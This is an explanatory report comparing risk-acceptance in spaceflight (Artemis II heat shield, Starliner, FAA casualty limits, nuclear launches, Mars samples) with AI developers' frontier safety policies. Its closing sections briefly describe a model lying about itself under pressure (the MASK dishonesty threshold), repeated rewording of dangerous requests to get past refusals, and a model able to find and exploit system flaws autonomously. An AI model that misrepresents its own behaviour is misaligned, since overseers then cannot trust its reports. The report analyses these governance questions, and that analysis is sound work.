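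The passenger can then ask questions aloud before signing and dating a consent form. The form names the launch vehicle and states that the passenger understands the risk and is on board voluntarily. Separately, the passenger waives claims against the government. Company employees who fly as crew receive training, but these rules require the company to warn them only that the government has not certified the vehicle.

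The statute behind the rules, in govinfo's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, also requires the government to inform passengers. When officials work out how much insurance a launch company needs, they gather information about what could go wrong in each phase of the flight, and they must give passengers anything relevant in writing.

The company's disclosure can be quite vague. The FAA's draft guide, *Informed Consent Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, gives the example of a hazard in a rocket engine's turbopump. The company should mention only a hazard in the propulsion system and describe the risk as catastrophic. The FAA wants to keep the text understandable and does not require companies to reveal trade secrets or break export controls. But a passenger learns very little from this, because a propulsion failure could be catastrophic on any rocket. The guide also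 recommends telling passengers if the company has accepted more risk than its own standards normally allow, which would be far more useful.

No government official has to find the risk to a passenger acceptable. The FAA licenses launches to protect the public, and Congress has largely barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board. The agency can restrict only design features and practices that have already caused a serious injury on a commercial flight or nearly caused one. Congress wanted to give a young industry time to develop with fewer rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The restriction was due to end in 2012, but Congress has postponed that date eight times, most recently to January 1, 2028.

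The record so far gives no strong reason to hurry. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* notes that by May 2025 no passenger had died on a commercial spaceflight, although a crew member died in a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. But so few people have flown this way that the record cannot rule out a substantial risk.

These consent rules do not cover NASA astronauts, even on commercial capsules, because the FAA counts them as neither the company's crew nor its passengers. NASA separately certifies those capsules, but only for carrying government astronauts. The same type of capsule can therefore carry astronauts with NASA's certification and, on another trip, a tourist who has been told in writing that the government has not certified it. The tourist gets a more detailed written warning than NASA's policy promises an astronaut,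 but no independent official has to agree that the tourist's flight is safe enough.

### The dispute over Orion's heat shield

The Artemis II crew knew they were flying with a flawed heat shield. Glover acknowledged that the shield and the parachutes had no fault tolerance, meaning nothing would take over if they failed (Fortune, 2026). Reid Wiseman, the commander, said in 2025 that the shield would be safe if the capsule kept to its new path through the atmosphere.

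By then NASA had few choices left. In *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*, Wattles traces the problem to a 2015 decision to build the shield from large blocks, which were easier to make than Apollo's honeycomb structure. Technicians had fitted the Artemis II shield before Artemis I flew. About 6% of the Artemis I shield's surface was porous enough for gas to escape, and that part didn't crack when the shield broke up, but the Artemis II shield had no porous areas.

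On January 8, 2026, Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, brought two sceptical former astronauts to headquarters to hear from the engineers. Danny Olivas, who had served on the independent review of the heat shield, arrived with serious doubts and left satisfied. The engineers' computer model had reproduced the conditions that led to cracking on Artemis I, and its predictions matched laboratory tests. Charlie Camarda, a heat shield specialist, remained opposed. Olivas conceded that the model could predict when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and Camarda considered their growth the real danger.

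*Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) also disputed the value of the new path. Camarda read the flight data as showing that 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks came off Artemis I's heat shield during the first burst of heating, before the part of the descent that NASA planned to change. Camarda concluded that the change would do little to stop the shield from breaking up.

That prediction was wrong. The crew landed safely in April, and NASA (2026) announced in October that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports nine damaged areas, compared with 103 after Artemis I. The new shield was less porous and would have been expected to suffer more damage on the old path, so the new path probably helped a great deal.

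Camarda's complaints about how NASA reached its decision are harder to dismiss. He had thought the crew would probably return safely, and feared that NASA would take a safe return as proof that its decision-making was sound. Olivas shared that concern, saying that "sometimes we get lucky."

Camarda alleges that Isaacman opened the January meeting by declaring the decision final and that the critics had no chance to present their case. This is partly supported by a journalist's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, in which Isaacman said at the outset that he accepted the decision to fly, and hoped that access to the experts would ease the two men's concerns. The meeting may have been a good way to explain the decision, but an objection there was unlikely to change it. Camarda had left NASA in 2019, so the decision did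 not require his signature.

The managers who cleared the launch were unanimous, which is reassuring only if people who disagreed could say so. Camarda claims that NASA staff and contractors were afraid to speak out, and that Dan Rasky, another heat shield expert, waited until he retired to oppose the flight on television. But Camarda is a party to the dispute, and one colleague's caution does not prove that dissent was impossible. Someone who declines a television interview may still object in a review.

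Camarda's warnings were public, so the astronauts almost certainly knew about them, but they had to get the details mostly from NASA engineers who believed the shield was safe. The team whose analysis persuaded Olivas worked at Johnson Space Center, as did the astronauts. Under the 2008 arrangement, the official responsible for restraining an overeager crew would therefore also have run the centre that had made the case for flying.

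### Who was in charge of Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two NASA astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first crewed test. Several thrusters failed during the approach, making the capsule hard to steer. After months of deliberation, NASA and Boeing brought it back empty. Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule nine months after they left, as Michigan Public reported.

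NASA published its investigators' findings in February 2026. Isaacman classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and found the "most troubling" failures in NASA's own leadership and decision-making, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

NASA's risk management rules call for "clear, transparent, and definitive" ways of accepting risk. The Starliner investigators found that the roles of the commercial crew programme, the space station programme and Boeing overlapped, which left it unclear who had the authority to decide. SpaceQ reports that NASA staff outside the crew programme felt shut out of critical decisions, and that people saw the programme's leaders as too willing to take risks and too dismissive of other views.

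NASA delayed calling the flight a mishap. A declaration soon after the docking would have moved responsibility for the investigation to NASA's safety office. Without one, who owned the risk remained unclear for an "excessive" time, according to a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel quoted in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Isaacman blamed the failure to declare a mishap on internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando (2026).

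According to The Space Review, witnesses also routinely told the investigators that managers in the crew programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. If that was true, asking those managers to accept the risk was a poor safeguard, because they had a strong motive to find it acceptable even if they signed every form correctly.

The astronauts' consent could not make up for this. Tests before an uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might face more heat than engineers had qualified them for. The capsule also had less backup than required for the engine firing that brings it out of orbit. This flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. Wilmore and Williams were experienced test pilots who knew that a new vehicle could have hidden faults, but in agreeing to fly, they relied on other people to find those faults.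 Once they were in orbit, they could no longer decline, because every way home carried some risk.

Despite the pressure to vindicate Starliner, NASA made the cautious choice and brought the capsule back without the astronauts. The disagreements were bitter and the lines of authority were confused, but the people who objected evidently had some influence.

In its annual report for 2025, the safety panel recommended that NASA require prompt declarations of mishaps and close calls, according to NASA's announcement. The panel also said technical authorities need independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. It worried that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain budgets were making it harder for NASA to oversee its commercial partners, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report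 flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. A technical authority who is formally independent but short of engineers may have little choice but to trust the contractor's analysis.

Starliner's next flight will carry no crew. In June 2026 it was possibly still a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*.

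## How the risk of spaceflight to the public is limited

People who live under a rocket's path do not sign a consent form or take part in the launch review. US law protects them mainly by limiting the risk a company may create. The limits apply to each commercial launch and each re-entry. To get a licence, a company must satisfy the FAA that it will meet them.

### The limits for people on the ground

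The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (current to August 13, 2026) sets the main limits. The collective risk to the public from one launch may not exceed 0.0001 expected casualties, which means that 10,000 launches at exactly this limit would kill or seriously injure one person on average. The risk to any individual may not exceed one in a million per launch. The same two limits apply separately to re-entry.

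To estimate the collective risk, engineers multiply the chance of a failure by the area in which falling wreckage would injure someone and by the number of people per square kilometre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking up over land with 10 people per square kilometre, and that its wreckage would injure anyone within a total of 1,000 square metres. The expected number of casualties is

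0.05 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.0005,

which is five times the limit. The company could build a more reliable rocket, or choose a path over land with one person per square kilometre, which would bring the figure down to half the limit. In practice, most companies launch over the sea.

These limits are far stricter than those for crews. NASA's requirement of 1 in 270 for a space station mission allows about 3,700 times the risk that the FAA permits for one member of the public. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because NASA's covers 210 days and a whole crew, but even for the ascent alone NASA allowed 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the public limit. The limit for staff who have to keep working at a neighbouring launch site is in between, at 1 in 100,000 per person. This order makes sense, because astronauts volunteer for the flight and the neighbouring staff at least chose to work near rockets,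 whereas most people under the flight path made no such choice.

The company itself makes the final decision to launch, through a mission director it must appoint. It must also appoint a safety official with direct access to the director. The director must ensure that the official's concerns are addressed. This is weaker than NASA's arrangement, in which an independent technical authority must agree before a manager accepts a risk.

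The public's main chance to comment is during environmental reviews, such as the one for Boca Chica. The FAA's July announcement, *LIFTOFF* (2026), describes a proposal that would let the agency waive environmental laws it considers unnecessary for launch licensing. Requirements that protect public health and safety would remain, but people could lose some opportunities to comment.

### A limit on how bad one accident could be

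A limit on expected casualties does not distinguish between frequent small accidents and rare large ones, so US launch law has a further rule for "high consequence events", such as accidents with multiple casualties. This rule concerns the number of casualties expected if a failure happens, however unlikely the failure is.

A company can comply in three ways. It can be ready to abort the flight, usually by destroying the rocket before it reaches a populated area. It can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties. Or it can persuade the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough.

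In the example above, a break-up over the more populated land would cause 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 expected casualties, ten times the limit. Halving the chance of a break-up would halve the expected casualties per launch, but not the expected casualties if a break-up happened. A company without a long record of successful flights would have to change the route or be able to abort the flight.

Launch companies find the rule hard to meet. The *Recommendation Report* (2026) of the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government representatives, describes the calculation as virtually impossible for re-entries because it covers all the land that debris might reach. The committee wants companies to show instead that the risk of such an event is "extremely remote". That would be more practical, but it would remove the rule's main strength, which is that it ignores the probability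 of failure.

The FAA's own proposal is narrower. It would let the operator of a spacecraft that falls from orbit uncontrolled skip the calculation by showing that the vehicle would break into pieces small enough to make multiple casualties unlikely. The FAA published this and two other proposals on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 9, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). None of the three would change the collective or individual limit. A separate rule that took effect the same day corrected errors in the regulations and, the FAA says, altered no obligations. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is planned for 2027.

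### Where the figures came from

The FAA's limits reflect those the federal launch ranges adopted more than 15 years ago. The ranges had long aimed to make rockets no more dangerous to people below than aircraft flying overhead.

An older version of the Code of Federal Regulations limited the expected casualties from a launch to 0.00003 each for debris, toxic gas and blast. A later version, which LegalFix reproduces, replaced these limits with a single total of 0.0001. The three older limits added up to 0.00009, so the permitted total barely changed. But the new limit allowed a launch whose risk came almost entirely from debris to be more than three times as risky as before.

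The rulemaking committee wants the FAA to consider higher limits. It points out that the agency began counting the danger to ships far from the launch site without raising the limits or explaining why it had kept them, so companies have to meet the same limits with more sources of risk included. The committee also thinks the limits could prevent launches from inland sites, and that they concentrate danger at sea by pushing companies toward the same ocean routes.

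The complaint about ships is reasonable, since a limit should change when the things counted under it change. The committee's argument from better technology is less convincing, because more reliable rockets and more accurate models should make the existing limits easier to meet. That is at least as good a reason to keep the limits as to relax them.

### No limit on the yearly total

The collective limit applies to each launch separately, so the total risk can grow without any company breaking the rules. The White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) calls for US launch ranges to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. If 1,000 took place at the collective limit, the public could expect one casualty every ten years. *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the government is also aiming for 10,000 licensed launches a year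 by 2035. At the same limit, the public could expect one casualty a year from those launches alone. Many launches pose much less risk than the limit allows, so the real figures should be lower.

As one remedy, the FAA suggested to its committee an annual risk "budget" for the whole industry. Each mission's share would depend on how much the vehicle can carry, and the budget would reflect the industry's value to the country compared with other kinds of transport. Some members were interested, but the committee could not agree on it.

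Until recently, the FAA had a yearly cap on the risk to aircraft. Its space office requires a hazard area around each launch, large enough that an aircraft outside it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by dangerous debris. The air traffic branch normally allows each hazard at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal accident. An aircraft just outside a hazard area could therefore meet the space office's standard but face far more risk than the air traffic branch normally allows.

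The FAA's *Application of the Acceptable Level of Risk to Space Missions* (2024) dealt with this gap by accepting up to a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident for each exposed flight, but limited the number of such flights to 6,412 in any 12 months. At the maximum risk for every flight, this gives

6,412 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00064 fatal accidents a year,

or about one every 1,560 years. The FAA chose the cap so that it could be 95% confident of no fatal accident in 80 years, which it took as an average lifetime.

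*FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that the FAA's Executive Safety Council removed the cap on June 8, 2026. Aircraft must still avoid the most dangerous areas. But if ten times as many flights were exposed, each at the maximum risk, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one fatal accident in 80 years. This overstates the danger, because most exposed flights face less than the maximum risk. Still, the FAA removed the cap when it was most likely to matter, because launches were expected to multiply.

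A launch can also meet the limits and still go badly wrong. Kelvin Coleman, who ran the FAA's space office when two Starships exploded in early 2025, told ProPublica that the risk from the accidents "was within the acceptable limits of our regulations" (republished in ScheerPost, 2026). He added that the growing number of launches warranted a hard look at how the FAA fits them into the airspace.

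### When the President has to approve a launch

Among launches that carry nuclear material, more dangerous ones can require approval from a higher authority. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a 2019 US presidential memorandum known as NSPM-20, sets these rules for both reactors and simpler devices that use heat from decaying material, such as plutonium, to keep a probe warm or powered.

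The memorandum sorts launches into three tiers, partly by the chance that an accident would give any member of the public a large dose of radiation. Doses are measured in rem, and the average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.

| Tier | What puts a launch in this tier | Who authorises a government launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to a set quantity | Head of the sponsoring agency |
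| II | A larger quantity, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem, or a reactor that uses low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after a review by several agencies |
| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem, or a reactor that uses any other nuclear fuel | The President, or for most civilian launches the director of the White House science office |

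NASA's Administrator can approve the launch of a plutonium-powered probe if the agency's analysts put the chance of a dose above 25 rem at 1 in 2 million, but if they put it at 1 in 500,000, the decision goes to the White House.

The memorandum also contains a guideline that the chance of such a dose should not exceed 1 in 100,000. The decision moves to a more senior official when the risk reaches a tenth of that limit. This is a sensible way to combine a limit on risk with a rule about who decides, because the senior official examines the launch well before its risk approaches the limit.

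The President does not have to decide on every Tier III launch, because the director of the science office can authorise civilian ones. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers, so under these rules they never need White House approval. A company's reactor could therefore need less senior approval than a NASA reactor that poses the same danger.

The tiers also don't depend on how many people an accident would harm. The safety analysis must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem, but an accident that would expose one person to a given dose puts a launch in the same tier as an equally likely accident that would expose 100,000.

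These details may soon matter more, because in April 2026 the White House (2026) told NASA to develop a reactor for the Moon's surface that would be ready to launch by 2030. NASA's Administrator could authorise the launch if the reactor used low-enriched uranium and its accident risk was low enough. A board from several agencies would first review NASA's safety analysis, but it would look for gaps rather than repeat the calculations, and it would report to the Administrator. The same initiative asks agencies to look for ways to make safety analysis and launch approval more efficient.

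### Bringing rocks back from Mars

A sample from Mars could conceivably contain a living organism that, if it escaped and spread, could affect people everywhere. Space agencies therefore plan to seal such samples, usually aiming for a chance of less than one in a million that even one unsterilised Martian particle gets out.

The European Space Agency asked the European Science Foundation, an association of research organisations, to review this goal. In 2012 the foundation's experts kept the figure of one in a million but applied it to particles as small as 0.01 micrometres across, instead of 0.2. They were concerned that very small biological particles, such as viruses, might also be dangerous.

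The one-in-a-million figure is the chance that a particle escapes. For an escape to cause a disaster, the particle would have to carry something alive that could survive on Earth and harm people or ecosystems. Most scientists consider this very unlikely, but nobody can calculate the probability because nobody knows whether Mars has life. The goal therefore applies to the chance of an escape, which engineers can control.

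How safe this is depends almost entirely on the chance that an escaped particle would kill everyone, which can't be estimated. If an escape were certain to kill everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, the same as Häggström calculated for an AI model with the same odds of killing everyone. That is 80 million times what the FAA allows for a launch. To stay within the FAA's limit, the chance that an escaped particle would kill everyone would have to be below 1 in 80 million. The chance may well be that low, but no measurement could confirm it.

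A US mission would probably need White House approval to bring samples back from Mars. A 1977 presidential directive covers experiments that might have large or lasting effects on the environment, and NSPM-20 replaced only its paragraph on nuclear launches. No other country would have to agree. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harming Earth's environment with material from space. COSPAR, an international scientific committee, publishes guidelines for sample return, but it cannot stop a mission. China plans to launch its own Mars sample mission around 2028 and will not need US permission.

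### Debris that lands in other countries

A rocket's upper stage can remain in orbit for years after launch and then fall to Earth uncontrolled. Large parts sometimes survive reentry. ProPublica reports that a 1,100-pound ring from a rocket landed on a remote village in Kenya, and that pieces of a SpaceX Falcon 9 turned up in a forest, a field and a warehouse in Poland.

Byers, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, estimated that falling rocket stages had roughly a 10% chance of killing or injuring at least one person over the following decade. The risk is uneven because a falling stage can land only at latitudes its orbit crosses. Rocket stages were about three times as likely to land at the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka and Lagos as at those of New York, Beijing and Moscow. The United States, China and Russia launch most rockets, so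 people in poorer countries bear much of the risk from other countries' space programmes.

Companies can often avoid this danger by steering the stage into an empty part of the ocean, but that uses fuel and may reduce what the rocket can carry. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that companies remove upper stages within 25 years of launch by bringing them down or moving them to an acceptable disposal orbit. Companies objected to the cost and questioned the FAA's authority, and the agency later withdrew the proposal.

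Current US rules can discourage companies from disposing of used rocket stages. A company that deliberately brings down a stage must meet the limits for re-entry or aim for a broad area of ocean, but a company that leaves the stage to fall doesn't have to do either. The rulemaking committee wants the FAA to drop or lighten the analysis for deliberate disposal, which would remove some of the disincentive, but requiring disposal would protect people on the ground more.

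Countries near a rocket's path can object, but usually they can't stop the launch. After a Starship exploded in January 2025, people in the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory, found debris on beaches and roads, and a car was damaged. That May the FAA raised the number of Starship launches it allowed that year from five to 25, according to a ProPublica story quoted by the blog Eschaton (2025). The following week Stephen Doughty, a British minister, wrote to the US State Department about the safety of people in the Turks and Caicos, Anguilla and the British Virgin Islands. In the letter, which ProPublica obtained, he asked the United States to consider a different launch site or trajectory for the next Starship.

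SpaceX launched from Boca Chica that month anyway. ProPublica reports that the FAA did expand airspace closures before launches. This protects passengers but not the people and houses below.

The Bahamas had more influence because SpaceX wanted to land Falcon 9 boosters there. The company hoped to land 20 in 2025, but landed only one before another Starship broke up nearby. The Bahamian authorities then stopped the landings until they had more environmental studies, according to the Jamaica Observer (2026), and allowed them again in February 2026. The Bahamas could stop the landings but had no power over Starship's path.

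Other governments have to help with launches they did not approve. When the FAA decided on new Starship trajectories, it expected Jamaica, Cuba, Mexico and the Cayman Islands to close their airspace for the southernmost flights. When Jamaica's airspace closed for a launch in May 2026, a flight from Florida to Kingston had to turn back to Miami and a British Airways flight was more than three hours late, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). A government could refuse to close its airspace, but refusing would only put aircraft in more danger unless it stopped the launch.

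### Who pays for the damage

Countries that do not get to approve a launch have a strong right to compensation. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object is liable for any damage the object does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. This includes launches by private companies. The victims' government has to make the claim, and an answer may take years. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

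The convention doesn't cover a launching country's own citizens. If the metal that hit Alejandro Otero's house in Florida had landed in another country, that country could have claimed against the United States without proving negligence. The Oteros had to claim under US law instead, and in May 2024 they asked NASA for more than $80,000.

US law also requires launch companies to carry insurance. The FAA works out the largest loss that a launch could reasonably cause, leaving out losses to third parties with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company must insure itself against third-party claims up to that amount, with a cap of $500 million. If claims exceed the insurance, the law has the government pay the excess up to a further limit, if Congress votes the money. The company is responsible for anything beyond that limit.

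This arrangement works reasonably well for a damaged roof or car, and it gives companies a financial reason to be careful. It is less useful for the worst accidents, which may be too unlikely to count toward the required insurance and too expensive for the company to cover. Money can support the family of someone who dies, but it cannot compensate the person who was killed. Compensation also requires a survivor to claim it and someone able to pay. If a Martian organism caused a worldwide epidemic, the country that brought it back would be among the victims.

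## How AI developers decide that a catastrophic risk is acceptable

A rocket company needs a licence from the FAA before it can launch. No US law requires a licence to release an AI model, so the companies that build the models decide for themselves whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable. They follow policies that they wrote and can change. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the strongest publicly available models, have both published their policies.

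### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company bases the decision on a Risk Report. Its specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees look for weaknesses in the draft, and outside experts whom the company trusts usually comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether training or release can go ahead.

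Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint members of its board. Neither body normally has to approve the decision.

In a Risk Report, the company must cover the disasters it considered, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and the precautions in place. It must then describe the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. The people who weigh those benefits also run a business that earns money from its models. NASA's Starliner managers had a similar conflict of interest.

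Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a new model can come out between reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases the model. If only staff use the model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so employees may use it for weeks before any analysis appears. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still seem reasonable.

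Anthropic's staff are well placed to object. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and most others receive a version with little removed. They can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate or to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But unlike NASA's technical authorities, none of them has a veto. The closest is the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving decisions to train or release models. The policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

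### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs and can recommend holding the model back. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, so someone can notice when the reasoning no longer holds. OpenAI also publishes its assessment results when it launches a model.

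In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained.

OpenAI has since proposed stricter checks on training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that wants to train the model writes an argument that the training is safe enough. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can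 veto the training.

This review process is closer to NASA's system than anything in the two companies' rules for releasing models, because no single executive can push the decision through and someone has the job of disagreeing. However, two of the three reviewers are in charge of research, so they may want the training to go ahead. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and described fully developed safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

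By November, OpenAI required a review each time a model moved from research to staff use, and again from staff use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Four outside organisations also evaluate its models and safeguards (listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific about who makes the decision. An appropriate governance body within the company must find the safety case adequate before general release, but the framework does not make clear who sits on it.

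### Limits on what a model can do

None of these policies sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, which trigger added safeguards, because a company can at least test what a model is able to do.

OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons are typical. A model reaches the second of three tiers when it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds, and another for models that can do AI research. It would consider that one crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI seemed to have doubled the pace of progress.

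A threshold cannot by itself determine how much risk is allowed. Suppose that two companies have equally capable models that have crossed the same threshold. If one has good filters and a few thousand users, and the other has poor filters and a hundred million users, the second model is far more dangerous. The decision therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the policies describe only in general terms. For example, two reviewers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions under OpenAI's rule, which bars the release of a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", unless the company can add measures that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

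OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has not published a limit to compare those estimates with. Its approach to harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections, is still exploratory, as are most of its tiers for loss of control. Anthropic (2026) said its Risk Reports "quantify risk" across all its released models, but its policy requires only an overall assessment, which need not include a number.

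The companies also define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's newer policy covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. A probability that might be tolerable for an accident with 50 deaths would be far too high for human extinction, so a company cannot sensibly apply one unstated standard of acceptable risk to the whole range.

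Thresholds become harder to use as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sensible default, because if the company is wrong, the result is some unnecessary protection.

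Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a release, and may instead lead the developer to add precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, which may well be adequate, and Astra is now available to the public.

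### Numbers that are not probabilities of harm

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has used numerical limits. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed a release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

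These limits are easier to check than the word "acceptable", but they are pass marks for tests. Suppose that a user keeps rewording a dangerous request, and that each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

The chance that anyone dies would then depend on how many people tried, how useful the answers were, and what else an attacker needed. The comparable figure in NASA's calculations would be the share of debris damage that an inspection misses, which is one input to the loss-of-crew probability. The limit on dishonesty is even further from a limit on harm. A model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass, although few people would trust its account of its own behaviour.

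*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) grades the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on how other hazardous industries manage risk. The criteria cover how well each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the companies failed to define a numerical risk tolerance or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

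The grades apply to written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They also predate the main 2026 revisions. But the 52% figure suggests that the companies share many gaps. One of these is the lack of a numerical tolerance, which they could not have fixed by copying each other.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

Anthropic's earlier policies came closer to setting a limit on acceptable risk. The company promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this promise with two lists. One contains precautions the company plans to take regardless of its competitors. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

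Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The danger to the public comes from all frontier models together. If one careful developer stopped while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. That developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

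Anthropic also found it impractical to specify years ahead which tests would reveal a dangerous model and which controls would make it safe. It now prefers to ask for a strong argument that a particular catastrophe is unlikely. Engineers therefore don't have to install outdated controls, but a breach is harder to recognise, because people can disagree about the strength of an argument more easily than about whether a company has installed a listed control.

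Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such a model have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Companies keep their most advanced models secret, so Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

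In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. That freedom is valuable, but the earlier policy had publicly specified when Anthropic would have to stop.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company publishes every version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least track any loosening. NASA's safety panel complained that the agency's risk limits for crews had shifted in a similar way, though those shifts were easier to measure because NASA expressed its limits in figures.

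### Marginal risk

Anthropic's argument about competitors relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the risk rival models already pose. In an invented example, existing models together create a 2% chance of a catastrophe over the next year, and one more model would raise it to 2.1%. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, which its developer could reasonably call small, but everyone else would still face a total risk of 2.1%.

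The comparison can also hide a steady increase. If ten companies each added 0.1 percentage points, the total would reach 3%, with no single company responsible for much of the rise. The baseline moves as well, because each new model becomes part of what the next one is compared with. If 20 releases in a row each raised the existing risk by 5%, the total would grow by a factor of

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65.

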